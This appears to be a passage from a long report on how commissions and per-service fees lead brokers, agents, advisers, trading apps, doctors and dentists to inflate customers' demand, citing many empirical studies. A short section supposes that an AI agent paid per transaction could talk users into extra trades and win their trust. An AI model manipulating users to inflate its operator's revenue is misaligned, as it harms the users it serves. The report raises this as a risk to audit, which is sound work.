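| | Through a broker | Directly from a lender | After adjustment |
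|---|---|---|---|
| Average loan | $451,000 | $420,000 | Broker loans still larger |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 75% | 70% | 0 to 4 points higher through brokers, depending on the lender |
| Interest-only loans | 29% | 17% | At least 50% more common through brokers at all eight lenders compared |
| Interest rate | No significant difference | No significant difference | Small differences in both directions |

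Brokers' clients borrowed 7.4% more on average in 2015 than people who went directly to a lender, and 9.4% more in 2012. ASIC doesn't give the gap in loan size after adjusting for differences between the two groups of borrowers, so it isn't clear how much of the 7.4% those differences explain. The figures for loan-to-value ratio suggest they explain a good deal of it. The unadjusted gap in that ratio was two to eight percentage points at individual lenders, and adjustment cut it by about half or more at most of them.

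For interest-only loans, by contrast, the gap widened after adjustment, which makes it harder to argue that brokers simply had more clients who wanted such loans. ASIC calculates that, at a rate of 6%, five interest-only years add about $37,000 to the total interest on a $500,000 loan.

The debt doesn't shrink during those five interest-only years, so the broker earns extra trail commission, but only a little over $100 in total. Interest-only loans more likely appealed to brokers because they helped clients borrow more. Some lenders tested whether a client could afford the loan by spreading repayments over the full 30 years, even though the client would have only 20 or 25 years to make them. ASIC found that these lenders made more interest-only loans.

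Brokers' clients did not get a better interest rate in return, although almost 60% of the recent and prospective broker clients in ASIC's survey thought a broker could get them a better deal than they would get directly from the lender.

Brokers can reply that their clients already wanted bigger loans. A young couple with a small deposit needs a broker more than someone who has banked at the same branch for thirty years. ASIC adjusted for age, income, expenses, occupation and the value and purpose of the property, among other things, but it had no usable credit scores and no record of how much people wanted to borrow before they met the broker. It wrote that it couldn't always explain the differences, and suggested having researchers pose as brokers' customers.

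The comparison could also hide demand inflation. ASIC compared people who had bought homes of similar value, so if a broker's generous estimate of what clients could afford led them to buy a more expensive house, the adjusted figures would leave out part of that effect. People who went directly to a lender dealt with bank staff who could earn bonuses for the loans they sold, in some cases more than double their salary. If brokers and bank staff both pushed clients to borrow more, the comparison would miss the increase common to both groups.

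ASIC also found that loan-to-value ratios tended to be higher where the trail commission was higher, but had no apparent relation to the upfront commission, which is the larger payment. The upfront result is only weak evidence against the idea that commissions inflated loans, because a difference of 0.10 percentage points in the upfront rate changes the commission on an extra $50,000 of borrowing by $50.

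In 2019 a royal commission into misconduct in Australian finance recommended that borrowers, not lenders, should pay mortgage brokers. Brokers objected that people wouldn't pay a large fee upfront and would go back to the big banks, and the government left commissions in place. But since January 2021 brokers have had a legal duty to act in their clients' best interests. Related rules ban bonuses tied to loan volume or special campaigns. They also base the upfront commission on the money a client uses, whereas lenders had commonly paid it on the whole amount they approved.

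A broker therefore no longer gains from getting approval for $50,000 that the client doesn't use, but still earns the $270 if the client spends it. The duty's effect on loan size is hard to judge because it began when interest rates were at a record low and house prices were rising fast, and both lead people to borrow more.

### Ten per cent of a client's earnings

A talent agent finds work for an actor or writer and typically takes 10% of what the job pays, so both want the pay to be higher. If the agent negotiates a fee up from $100,000 to $150,000, the client keeps another $45,000 and the agent gets another $5,000.

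A talent agent and a client can disagree about whether to take a job at all. Suppose a film company offers an actor $100,000 for three months abroad. She has small children and is tired, and would want at least $120,000 after commission to do it. If she accepts, she keeps $90,000 and is $30,000 worse off by her own reckoning. Her agent earns $10,000 for perhaps a week of phone calls. Because the agent shares in her pay but doesn't have to go away, the agent gains from almost any job she can be talked into. A sports agent is in the same position when a sponsor wants to film on a player's rest day.

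An agent who expects to represent someone for twenty years has a reason to be careful, since a client who burns out or leaves stops paying commission. That reason is weaker when careers are short or clients often change agents.

Hollywood's dispute over packaging fees shows what happens when an agent's pay no longer depends on the client's. In television, a large agency would often offer a studio several of its clients, such as a writer, a director and a star, as a package. The studio paid the agency a fee for the show, and the agency gave up its 10% commission from those clients. A common fee was 3% of what the network paid for each episode, another 3% if the show made money, and 10% of the profits.

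Suppose a network pays $2 million an episode, of which the writer earns $40,000. The agency would earn $4,000 from an ordinary commission but $60,000 from a packaging fee, before any share of profits. If it gets the writer a raise of $10,000 an episode, it earns another $1,000 on commission but nothing more from a packaging fee. If the show becomes profitable, the agency with the packaging deal loses about $1,000, because the raise reduces the profits it shares. The packaging fee also gives the agency a reason to match the writer with its own clients, even if a director from another agency would suit the script better.

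The agencies answered that packaging saved writers the 10% and helped get shows made. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, considered the fees a conflict of interest. In April 2019 it told its members to fire any agent who wouldn't accept a new code of conduct, and more than 7,000 did. The guild and the largest agencies also sued each other. United Talent Agency was the first of the four biggest to settle, in July 2020, and WME was the last, in February 2021. They agreed to stop taking packaging fees by mid-2022 and to limit their ownership of production companies to 20%.

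The settlement restored agents' financial interest in raising writers' pay. But an agent who earns 10% of an actor's pay still gains when the actor accepts work they would be better off refusing.

Very little of this is based on measurement. The case against packaging came mainly from contracts, writers' accounts and figures that the guild gathered for its own campaign. There seems to be no study of talent or sports agents comparable to Levitt and Syverson's. Such a study would need to compare the jobs clients take on an agent's advice with those they take on the advice of someone who earns nothing from the job. Thousands of writers worked without agents for over a year, but the pandemic shut down production for part of that time, so their earnings and workloads provide little evidence of what their agents had been doing.

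## A fee for each trade: stockbrokers, advisers and trading apps

An actor's agent has to wait until somebody offers a job, but a stockbroker can arrange a trade at any time, because a client who owns shares can always sell them and buy others. A broker who earns a fee on each trade makes money from the swap whether or not the new shares are better than the old ones. Trading a client's account mainly for the fees is called churning.

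Suppose a client owns $100,000 of shares and the broker charges 1% of the value of each trade. Selling everything and buying replacements costs the client about $2,000. A client who does this once a year must earn about 2% to break even. One who does it six times a year must earn about 12%, which is more than American shares return in an average year. Any one of those trades can look reasonable, because the broker gives a reason why one company will do badly and another well. Share prices move for so many reasons that the client can't tell afterwards whether the trade was needed. Regulators who suspect churning therefore look at single trades and also at turnover, which is how much of the portfolio the client replaces in a year.

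### What heavy trading costs

Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, measured the cost of trading for 66,465 American households with accounts at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The average household replaced 75% of its portfolio each year and earned 16.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. The households that traded most earned 11.4%. Over six years, $100,000 would have grown to about $269,000 at the market's rate, $249,000 at the average household's and $191,000 at the heaviest traders'.

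Barber and Odean, as quoted by Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha, report "very little difference in the gross performance" of households that traded often and those that traded rarely. Gross performance is the return before costs, so the heavy traders chose shares about as well as the others and fell behind mostly because of trading costs.

A discount broker carries out orders cheaply and gives little or no advice, so probably nobody was phoning these households to suggest trades. Barber and Odean think overconfidence can explain why the households traded so much. If people overtrade without encouragement, churning is harder to study, because a busy account doesn't prove that a broker inflated the client's demand. Researchers need to know how much the client would have traded anyway.

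### Bank customers who rely on advice

*Trading on Advice* (Hackethal, Inderst and Meyer, 2010) came closer to this by studying 368 customers of a large German bank who had no other bank and, apart from insurance, no investments elsewhere. In July 2007, interviewers asked them how strongly they agreed that they constantly relied on their adviser, and the bank supplied records of their trades over the previous two years.

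About three-quarters agreed. After adjusting for portfolio size, income, education, attitude to risk and other differences, Hackethal and colleagues found that these customers traded over 20% more by value than the rest and brought the bank 24% more revenue, or roughly €500 a year extra for an average customer. The bank also sent its advisers a weekly list of products to promote. These products made up a third of the average customer's purchases, and the share was almost ten percentage points higher among customers who relied on advice. So these customers showed signs of both steering and demand inflation.

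These advisers didn't earn commissions, because German wage agreements leave little room for performance pay. But the branch's pay depended on customers' activity, and the bank judged advisers mainly on the revenue their customers brought to the branch. Managers could put pressure on advisers and influence their promotion, so advisers had reason to worry about their careers if that revenue was low. Advisers also had targets for contacting every customer several times a year.

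Customers who relied on advice moved more money, but they didn't make significantly more trades. This fits how the branch earned its income, since customers paid a percentage of the sum they invested. Churning, meaning frequent needless trades, therefore isn't quite the right word for what happened at this bank. However, the comparison of trade numbers adjusts for how often customers spoke to their adviser, and those who spoke more often did trade more often. The adjustment may therefore hide part of the adviser's influence.

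### Whether advisers cause the trading

Hackethal and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that customers who rely on advice trade more simply because people who enjoy trading see more of their advisers and come to trust them. Only 12% of the customers said they usually took the initiative before a trade, while 45% said the adviser mostly or always did. A smaller group of advisers put their own share of the initiative at 80%. Customers who had been with an adviser longer didn't rely on them more, as they should have if trust grew out of years of trading together. Among customers who had equally frequent contact with their advisers, those who relied on advice still traded 19% more by value.

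This is fairly good evidence that keen traders weren't just seeking out advisers. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the customers who relied on advice would otherwise have neglected their savings. Someone with €50,000 in a current account may need to be told to buy something, and an adviser on a flat fee might well tell them to. Hackethal and colleagues concede that the customers wouldn't necessarily have been better off without advice.

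*Financial advisors* (Hackethal, Haliassos and Jappelli, 2012) found that advised accounts earned less after costs than self-managed accounts, partly because advised accounts had higher turnover. An earlier version of the paper covers 32,751 customers of a German discount brokerage over 66 months. The simple averages in that version favored advisers, and the negative result appeared only after the researchers corrected for differences between people who choose an adviser and people who don't. It therefore deserves less confidence than a result from a study that assigns advisers at random. *The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases* (Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues, 2017) found that advisers at a Swiss bank worsened the results of clients' share trading, although they reduced some of the clients' usual mistakes.

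More trading through an adviser isn't always a sign of inducement. From 2009, clients of a German online bank could choose to pay 0.7% to 1% of their portfolio each year. In return, the bank dropped its charge for buying a mutual fund, which averaged 2%, and passed on to them the payments it received from fund companies. *Switching from commissions on mutual funds to flat-fees* (Meyer, Uhr and colleagues, 2023) compared 699 advised clients who switched to the annual fee with similar clients who stayed on commission. The switchers called the advisers much more often, traded more through them and became at least 38% more likely to follow a recommendation.

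Trading on advice therefore rose just when the bank stopped earning anything from the extra fund purchases. The advisers earned fixed salaries throughout and recommended similar products under both schemes. Buying funds had become cheaper for the clients who switched, but Meyer and colleagues think trust mattered more. In a survey, the 45 respondents who paid the flat fee rated the advice as fairer and better than under commission, although it was the same advice. The clients chose the scheme themselves, so we can't infer that everyone would react this way. The bank did have a new financial interest in the size of these clients' portfolios, which grew by an average of about €31,000 compared with those of clients who stayed on commission.

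### Sending in false clients

Account records always leave some doubt about whether advised clients were different to begin with. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, removed that doubt by sending trained visitors to real advisers and assigning each visitor's holdings and beliefs in advance. Schoar (2015), in *Middle Class Economics Forum*, describes more than 250 visits in and around Boston by professional mystery shoppers, half in their thirties and half in their early fifties. The shoppers asked how to invest retirement savings held outside their employer's plan.

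Some visitors wanted to chase returns by buying whatever had recently gone up. Some kept their savings in their employer's shares, which is risky because they could lose their job and their savings together. Others had a textbook portfolio of index funds, which hold the whole market and charge low fees.

These portfolios help distinguish advice that serves the client from advice that earns fees. Chasing returns is a mistake that brings the adviser business. Holding the employer's shares is also a mistake, but the adviser earns nothing while the client holds them. The index funds are a sound choice, but they earn the adviser very little. An adviser who cared only about the client would correct the first two visitors and leave the third alone, while one who cared only about fees would encourage the first and tell the other two to sell.

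The advisers behaved more like the second kind. They encouraged visitors to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds, even on visitors who arrived with index funds. Managers of active funds pick the investments and charge more for it. Schoar reports that the advisers strongly urged active funds in half the visits and encouraged index funds in only 7.5%. If they mentioned fees, they usually played them down. Advisers with a legal duty to put clients first gave less biased advice than ordinary brokers, though the two groups may also differ in how they are paid and in who chooses the job.

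Moving a client from index funds to active funds is mostly steering, since the same savings end up in a more expensive product. If the annual charge rises from 0.1% to 1%, the client pays $900 more a year on $100,000. Chasing returns is closer to demand inflation, because someone who buys last year's winners has a reason to trade again next year. But the visitors didn't invest any money, so the study measures what advisers recommended but not how much trading would have followed.

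Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, used the same method on commission-paid life insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended whole life insurance, which combines cover with a savings plan, to visitors who would have done better with simple term insurance. Whole life insurance pays the agent a higher commission and costs far more for the same cover, so steering a household towards it also increases the household's spending. Agents also tended to go along with visitors' existing beliefs, even wrong ones.

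### Advisers who follow their own advice

Advisers can give bad advice because they believe in it, as well as out of greed. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, looked at how Canadian advisers invested their own money. The advisers traded a lot, chased returns and bought expensive active funds, much as their clients did. Many kept doing so after leaving the profession, when they no longer had clients to impress.

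The Canadian advisers seem to have believed what they told people. An adviser who recommended active funds purely for the commission would keep their own savings in something cheaper. The Chicago estate agents did something similar when they held out for better prices on their own houses than on their clients'.

If so, much of the bad advice is sincere and isn't inducement by McGuire's definition. It might not count as demand inflation either, if advisers on a flat fee share the same beliefs and would give the same advice. Commission may still be the cause. A firm that earns its money from trading fees benefits from hiring people who sincerely believe in trading, because they sell with conviction and without discomfort. People who think clients should buy an index fund and hold it won't earn much there, and will probably leave.

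Mistaken beliefs can't explain everything. The German bank's list of promoted products could change from week to week, and it's hard to imagine that the advisers' sincere opinions changed with it.

Clients are sometimes responsible too. Hackethal, Laudenbach and colleagues found that when clients took an active part in the meeting, advisers departed markedly from their usual recommendations and the clients ended up with less diversified portfolios. The researchers compare these advisers to doctors who prescribe antibiotics because a patient insists.

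### Free trades and payment for order flow

Many trading apps now charge no commission on shares. In the United States, these apps often send their users' orders to a trading firm, which buys shares at a slightly lower price than it sells them for and keeps the difference. The firm pays the app for sending the orders. This arrangement, called payment for order flow, is another kind of activity-based pay, although the user is never billed for it.

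Suppose the trading firm pays the app 20 cents for an order of 100 shares. A user who places one such order a month brings the app $2.40 a year, and a user who places one every working day brings about $50. The app may also earn interest on users' cash or charge them for a subscription, but the payments for orders give it the same reason as a broker to want more trades.

Payment for order flow creates two conflicts of interest. The app may send an order to the trading firm that pays it most, even if another would give the user a better price. Much of the argument about these payments concerns this form of steering. The app also earns more if users place more orders, and a rule that guaranteed the best price on every order would not change that incentive. Free trading may make the second conflict worse, because a $10 commission gives people a reason to stop and think.

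### Notifications, points and leaderboards

Trading apps can send notifications and award points instead of having brokers phone clients. Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues tested four such features on 9,140 people for Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (*Digital engagement practices*, 2024).

Each participant received 10,000 experimental pounds, worth 50p in real money, and spread them over nine invented investments. For the next five minutes, prices moved unpredictably around a steady upward trend. Participants could trade, or they could earn a penny at a time by copying short strings of letters and numbers. Every trade after the first allocation cost 2% of its value. The best plan was to invest everything at the start, leave it alone and spend the five minutes copying strings.

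Few people seem to have followed it. Participants with a plain version of the app made an average of 13.6 trades. A second group, who saw a new notification every 15 seconds, such as a message that Company F had recently gained and a question about whether it was time to buy or sell, made 1.5 more trades, an increase of 11%. A third group could win points for buying shares, and more points meant a better chance of winning £10. There were so many participants that a place in the draw was worth about a tenth of a penny, but this group still made 1.6 more trades than the group with the plain app, an increase of 12%.

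Neither prices that flashed red and green nor a leaderboard of successful traders had a clear effect on the number of trades. But all four features distracted people from the paid typing and reduced the amount they completed by 8% to 25%.

None of the features gave people information that could improve their trading, so useful advice can't explain the increase. The plain app stands in for the flat-fee benchmark because it offered similar people the same investments without the encouragement. Few studies of human advisers have such a clean comparison.

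In an experiment for the Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), 2,430 Canadians traded six invented stocks over seven simulated weeks, and earned more real money if their portfolio did well. Participants who received points of almost no value for buying or selling made 39% more trades than the control group. Those who saw a list of the most-traded stocks didn't trade more often, but they were 14% more likely to trade the stocks on the list.

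Gathergood and colleagues suggest that points may have had a smaller effect in Britain because trades there carried a fee. If they are right, apps with free trading have more to gain from such features than brokers who charge for each order.

*Gamification Revisited*, a follow-up by the Ontario Securities Commission with 3,509 people, found that a leaderboard ranking participants by their weekly returns made them trade 14% less. The Commission had expected that leaderboards might encourage trading, since they increase people's use of other kinds of apps. The table gives the main results of all three experiments.

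| Feature | Experiment | Number of trades | What people traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Britain | 11% more | Larger share of trades in the riskiest investments |
| Points and prize draw | Britain | 12% more | Larger share of trades in the riskiest investments |
| Flashing prices | Britain | No clear change | No clear change |
| Leaderboard | Britain | No clear change | Larger share of purchases in the riskiest investments |
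| Points of almost no value | Ontario, first | 39% more | No change in trading of the most-traded stocks |
| List of most-traded stocks | Ontario, first | No increase | Listed stocks 14% more likely to be traded |
| Feed of other users' posts | Ontario, follow-up | No clear change | 12% more trading in promoted stocks |
| Numbers of users buying and selling | Ontario, follow-up | No clear change | No clear change |
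| Option to copy a successful trader | Ontario, follow-up | No clear change | 18% more trading in promoted stocks |
| Leaderboard | Ontario, follow-up | 14% less | Not a main question |

Features that steer people's choices often don't make them trade more. The copying feature would have looked harmless if judged only by the number of trades, and so would the Ontario points if judged only by which stocks people bought.

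### What play money can't show

The German bank's customers made 15 trades in two years, and the British participants with the plain app made almost as many in five minutes. People who sign up for a trading experiment expect to trade, and they have only pennies to lose. An 11% increase from such a high starting point may not carry over to someone who checks their pension twice a year. The real effect could be smaller, because people are more careful with their savings, or larger, because an app can send notifications for years.

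The extra trades did no measurable harm to returns in the British experiment. Each trade lowered a participant's return by about 0.1 percentage points, so one and a half more would lower it by about 0.15 points, and luck made a far bigger difference over five minutes. Gathergood and colleagues also point out that they tested each feature separately, whereas real apps combine many. They couldn't see whether such features lead people to open an account or deposit more money, which would be the more serious kinds of demand inflation. Every participant had already received money to invest, so no version of the app could have made someone want to start investing.

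Some evidence from real accounts is consistent with the experiments. Gathergood and colleagues cite Moss (2022), who found that notifications of a 5% price move on Robinhood, an American trading app, raised trading by 25% just afterwards. Some of those trades might have happened later anyway. They also cite Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2022), who found that a large broker's notifications led clients to trade with more borrowed money. The effect was greatest among young, male and inexperienced investors.

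### Why apps are the closest precedent for AI agents

The stockbroker in the earlier model stopped after four hours of calls because the calls were tiring and unpleasant. An app can send another notification for almost nothing, so the main limit is how many users get annoyed and mute or delete it. One design also reaches every user at once. In the British experiment, an 11% increase was only one or two trades per person, but it could be worth a great deal to an app with millions of users.

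Companies can also show two versions of a screen to randomly chosen users and keep the one that brings in more orders. This can inflate demand even if nobody at the company intends it or knows why the winning version worked. The Ontario leaderboard shows how easily designers can guess wrong without such a test. The Commission recommends that firms use the same method to check whether their features harm users.

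An AI agent whose operator earns money from transactions would share all of this with a trading app. Unlike the app, it could also talk to users about their plans, answer their doubts and win their trust as a human adviser does. At the German bank, the customers who relied most on their adviser also moved the most money.

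## A fee for each service: doctors, dentists and repairers who diagnose the need

A dentist who tells a patient that a tooth needs a filling also earns the fee for filling it. Most patients will agree because they came to find out what they needed, whereas a broker or a trading app has to persuade an investor that a trade is a good idea. If activity-based pay inflates demand anywhere, it should do so in occupations like dentistry, where the same expert decides what the customer needs and is paid to supply it.

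Medicine is also the easiest of these trades to study, because insurers and governments record millions of treatments and sometimes change their payment rates for reasons unrelated to patients' health. But insured patients often pay little of the bill, so they have less reason to resist a doctor's advice than a driver has to resist a mechanic's. Results from medicine may therefore overstate what happens when customers pay the full price.

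### Doctors who seemed to create births

Places with more surgeons tend to have more operations. Surgeons may create work for themselves, or they may settle where more people need operations. To try to separate the two explanations, economists first predicted the number of surgeons in each area from features that attract doctors but shouldn't affect the need for surgery, such as pleasant surroundings. They then checked whether areas predicted to have more surgeons also had more operations.

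*Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths* (Dranove and Wehner, 1994) applied this method to births. An obstetrician might talk a pregnant woman into a caesarean section, but has very little influence over whether she gets pregnant. The method still produced apparent evidence that obstetricians were increasing the number of births. One reason was that the first step didn't properly separate the supply of doctors from the demand for them. For example, a pleasant suburb may attract both obstetricians and young families. Another reason was that women cross county lines to give birth, so a town with a big maternity hospital has many obstetricians and many births.

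Surgeons may still induce demand, because they have far more influence over operations than obstetricians have over pregnancies. But we can't test this with a method that finds inducement even where there is almost none. Johnson and Rehavi (2016) report in *Physicians Treating Physicians* that after this criticism economists turned to outside events that changed doctors' incentives.

### When births fell and fees changed

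Falling birth rates in the 1970s cut American obstetricians' incomes. They had little control over the number of births, but a caesarean usually pays the doctor more than a vaginal delivery. According to Johnson and Rehavi's summary, Gruber and Owings (1996) found that a 5% fall in income led obstetricians to raise the caesarean rate by one percentage point, consistent with the income effect. A national fall in births shouldn't make surgery more necessary for the women who still have babies, so this finding is better evidence than a count of doctors.

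This evidence isn't conclusive, because other things were changing too. Fertility fell again by about 10% between 1989 and 1996, but this time the caesarean rate also fell, by about 13%. One possible explanation is that many more patients had joined managed care plans, which remove much of the doctor's financial reward for choosing surgery.

The evidence that higher Medicaid fees lead to more caesareans is weaker than it first looked. Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1998), in *Physician Fees and Procedure Intensity*, concluded that the smaller extra fee Medicaid pays for caesareans could explain half to three-quarters of the difference in caesarean rates between Medicaid and privately insured patients. A replication with the same data, *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, attributes much of the apparent effect to coincidental trends. The original sample also accidentally omitted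 some births, and including them shrinks the effect further. In the replication, an extra $1,000 for a caesarean raises the rate by about one percentage point, whereas the original estimate was 0.7 points per $100. Inflation accounts for part of that gap, but probably not most of it.

A better test comes from a change in how Medicare adjusts doctors' fees for local costs such as rent and wages. In 1997 it merged 210 payment areas into 89, so some doctors' fees rose and others' fell merely because the boundaries had changed. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, found that a 2% rise in fees led to about 3% more care. Together, the higher fees and extra care would increase Medicare's spending by about 5%. Doctors provided about the same number of services, but the average service was more intensive.

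The increase was concentrated in elective procedures such as cataract surgery, while cancer procedures and dialysis barely responded. This fits demand inflation, because a doctor has more room to sway a patient when the need is a matter of judgement. It also fits the innocent explanation that a higher fee persuades an eye surgeon to operate on Saturdays, so patients who already wanted the operation may get it sooner.

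Health outcomes can help tell these apart. When fees rose by 1%, patients with heart disease received about 0.9% more care, but Clemens and Gottlieb found no significant change in their deaths, hospital stays or heart attacks. The extra chemotherapy, by contrast, lengthened lung cancer patients' lives. But the estimates for heart patients are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, and they don't measure whether people felt better.

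Higher fees may also change what doctors are able to sell. Clemens and Gottlieb found modest evidence that higher fees encouraged doctors other than radiologists to provide MRI scans. A doctor who buys a scanner earns more by recommending scans, a direct stake that doctors who send patients elsewhere don't have.

### Salaried doctors and dentists

Doctors affected by a fee change already earn more by doing more, so comparing them with salaried doctors comes closer to showing what they would do if their choices didn't affect their pay.

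Hickson and colleagues (1987) ran a randomised trial that paid some trainee paediatricians for each visit and others a salary. The trainees on fees scheduled more visits, mostly for healthy children, and some of these went beyond what guidelines recommended. They also missed fewer of the recommended visits and were more often there when their own patients came in. So the fee led to both needed and unneeded visits. The trial was small, and trainees may not behave like doctors who have a practice to run.

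Conrad, Maynard and colleagues found no significant relation between how primary care doctors were paid and how much care their patients used or what it cost. Patients' age, sex and insurance benefits mattered more. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to pay arrangements, so other differences between them could hide an effect. But a family doctor who mainly sees patients and refers them elsewhere may also have less to gain from overtreatment than a surgeon does.

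Dentists can sell more treatment by recommending it. In 1992 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer took his six-year-old daughter to a dentist in Chicago to get her used to the chair. She had no toothache, but the dentist wanted to X-ray her. *First do no harm* (Chalkley and Listl, 2018) begins with this story and then examines about 1.3 million courses of treatment that dentists in Scotland's public health service provided between 1998 and 2007.

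Some of these dentists earned a salary. The others received a fixed sum for each registered patient and a fee for each treatment, including X-rays. Dentists switched between the two arrangements about 500 times in the records, so Chalkley and Listl could compare the same dentist under both. They also adjusted for lasting differences between patients. Dentists took an X-ray in 19.3% of courses of treatment. Moving from salary to fees raised the probability of an X-ray by 6 percentage points for patients who paid most of the cost themselves and by 6.8 points for patients who were exempt from charges. Both increases are about a third of the average rate.

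Dentists' use of X-rays did not rise before they switched to fees, as it should have if they switched because they had already become keener on X-rays. But only about 13% of the dentists switched, and they may care more about money than the rest.

The fee also mattered less for people who saw dentists often. Among patients with at least ten courses of treatment over the decade, it made no significant difference for those who paid, but it still raised exempt patients' chance of an X-ray by about 4 percentage points. Perhaps dentists find it hard to justify another X-ray soon after the last one, especially to someone who has to pay for it.

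The salaried dentists might have been taking too few X-rays. Chalkley and Listl checked this in part by leaving out root canal work, which normally requires an X-ray. If salaried dentists had been skipping those X-rays, the gap should have narrowed, but it hardly changed. The result doesn't show whether they took too few in less obvious cases, where dentists may reasonably disagree. Extra X-rays carry a small risk of cancer, and no dose of radiation is known to be safe.

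### When the patient is a doctor

When the right treatment is uncertain, we can look at what experts accept for themselves. A doctor who gives birth still takes advice from an obstetrician, who may earn more from surgery. But the doctor giving birth can check the advice against her own knowledge, and she earns nothing from agreeing to an operation. KAZU (2013), a Californian radio station, compared such patients to drivers who know about cars and push back against unnecessary repairs.

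Johnson and Rehavi matched California's register of licensed doctors with its birth records from 1996 to 2005. They compared 3,286 doctors having their first child with about 580,000 other first-time mothers in families where at least one parent had a college degree. Most gave birth in hospitals where obstetricians usually earned more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth. The others used hospitals that belonged to a health insurer. The insurer paid almost all its doctors a salary and bore the cost of any surgery, so both it and its doctors had reason to avoid caesareans.

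The table shows how caesarean rates differed after adjustment for age, education, medical risks and other characteristics. The reference group is mothers who weren't doctors and gave birth in ordinary hospitals, whose rate was 29.1%.

| | Ordinary hospitals | Insurer's own hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers who weren't doctors | Reference group | 4.9 points lower |
| Mothers who were doctors | 2.0 points lower | 1.5 points lower |

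The hospital's financial incentive had a large effect on how often ordinary mothers had caesareans, but almost none on the rate among mothers who were doctors. Fees would seem to have added 4.9 caesareans per 100 births if salaried hospitals are the benchmark, but only about two if the doctors' rate is. Part of the larger gap may therefore exist because salaried hospitals did too few caesareans. Ordinary mothers there had more serious tears and more haemorrhages than in other hospitals, though some women might accept that risk to avoid major surgery.

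The doctors' rate approximates the flat-fee benchmark more closely because it reflects what people choose when they know nearly as much as the expert and have no financial interest in the answer. The approximation isn't exact, because mothers who are doctors differ from other mothers in ways besides knowledge.

Johnson and Rehavi consider whether several of these differences explain the gap. A dislike of surgery probably doesn't, because doctors were no less likely to schedule a caesarean in advance. In ordinary hospitals the whole gap came from caesareans that obstetricians decided on after labour had begun, when a patient has little chance to get a second opinion. Income lost during a long recovery probably doesn't explain the gap either, because other self-employed women had about the same caesarean rate as educated women generally. Doctors may choose better obstetricians, but that doesn't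 seem to explain the whole gap. In Texas, where some records name the obstetrician, doctors were 6.5% less likely to have a caesarean than other patients of the same obstetrician, although this estimate is less certain.

The Texas records also give most doctors' specialities. Mothers who were doctors in the fields most relevant to childbirth had caesarean rates about 4 percentage points below other mothers, while those in less relevant fields were only about 1 point below. High income and status in the hospital do not easily explain this difference, because doctors in less relevant fields, such as geriatricians, have them too.

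In ordinary hospitals, mothers who were doctors had fewer caesareans, and their babies had fewer injuries than other mothers' babies. The doctors also had fewer infections and fewer serious tears, even though they had more vaginal births, which cause the tears. Johnson and Rehavi can't rule out that obstetricians took more care with colleagues, but any extra care didn't involve more treatment, since the doctors' hospital bills were slightly lower.

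An obstetrician might prefer a caesarean for convenience as well as money, because it is usually quicker than a vaginal birth and its timing is easier to predict. Lefevre (2014), in *Physician induced demand for cesarean sections*, looked for extra caesareans just before doctors' leisure periods in more than 1.3 million American deliveries, and found that the number performed for doctors' convenience was close to zero.

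### Taxi passengers and a patient with healthy enough teeth

Researchers can remove much of the uncertainty about what a customer needs by using trained customers, like those who visited the Boston financial advisers. They could also audit AI agents this way. Taxi rides are convenient to study because the passenger needs to get from one place to another and a map shows the shortest route. The driver, like the dentist, chooses how much of the service to supply.

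Balafoutas and colleagues sent trained passengers on taxi rides in Athens and recorded the routes. Drivers took longer detours when the passenger seemed not to know the city. They were also more likely to add a false surcharge or use the wrong tariff when the passenger seemed foreign. Only the detour is demand inflation, since it sells the passenger extra kilometres, while the other two overcharge for a ride of the same length. The experiment shows that drivers inflate more when they expect the customer not to notice. It doesn't compare different kinds of pay, because all the drivers earned money by the kilometre.

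Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel did something similar with dentists in Zurich, sending the same test patient, whose teeth needed no treatment, to many practices. Most dentists correctly recommended none, but a sizeable minority proposed fillings. Some of these recommendations might be explained by honest dentists reading the same X-ray differently. But dentists with short waiting times were more likely to propose unnecessary work. This may be because they had empty appointments to fill, or possibly because worse dentists have fewer patients.

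### How large the effects are

Dranove and Wehner's criticism applies to comparisons between places with many doctors and places with few. It doesn't apply to the Medicare fee changes or the Scottish dentists' switches, which are good evidence that pay affects how much treatment people receive. A more serious problem for both is that some of the extra treatment may have been useful. Only the study of doctors as patients also indicates how much treatment well-informed people would have accepted.

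In that study, mothers who were doctors were about 7.5% less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers, and those with the most relevant knowledge were 12.7% less likely. So perhaps only one caesarean in ten went beyond what an informed patient would have agreed to. The effect on dental X-rays looks larger, at about a third of the average rate, but some of the extra X-rays may have been worthwhile. An X-ray is also much easier to recommend than surgery.

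These experts inflated demand by adding to a service that people had already come for, so they didn't have to create a new want. The mothers were already in labour, the dental patients were in the chair, and the taxi passengers had somewhere to go.

Obstetricians earned little from the extra caesareans. Medicare's fees, which Johnson and Rehavi use as a guide, were $2,295 for a caesarean and $1,926 for a vaginal delivery. Two extra caesareans per 100 births therefore brought obstetricians about $7 per birth, or roughly $30 million a year across the United States. If every mother had been treated like the mothers who were doctors, hospital and doctors' charges would have been nearly $2 billion lower. Insurers rarely pay hospitals' list prices, so the real saving would have been smaller, but still far more than obstetricians gained.

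## Whether sellers can create new wants

Doctors, dentists and repairers mostly inflate demand for something the customer already came for. Since the 1950s, economists have argued about whether sellers can also create wants, and what would be wrong with doing so.

### Galbraith's argument and Hayek's reply

The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought sellers created wants all the time. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, attacked the belief that a rich country should keep producing more because its people still want more. His argument has four steps:

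1. More production is worth having only if people urgently want the goods.
2. A want can justify producing something only if it arose independently of that production.
3. In a rich society, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies. It does so passively, when people see what their neighbours have bought, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship.
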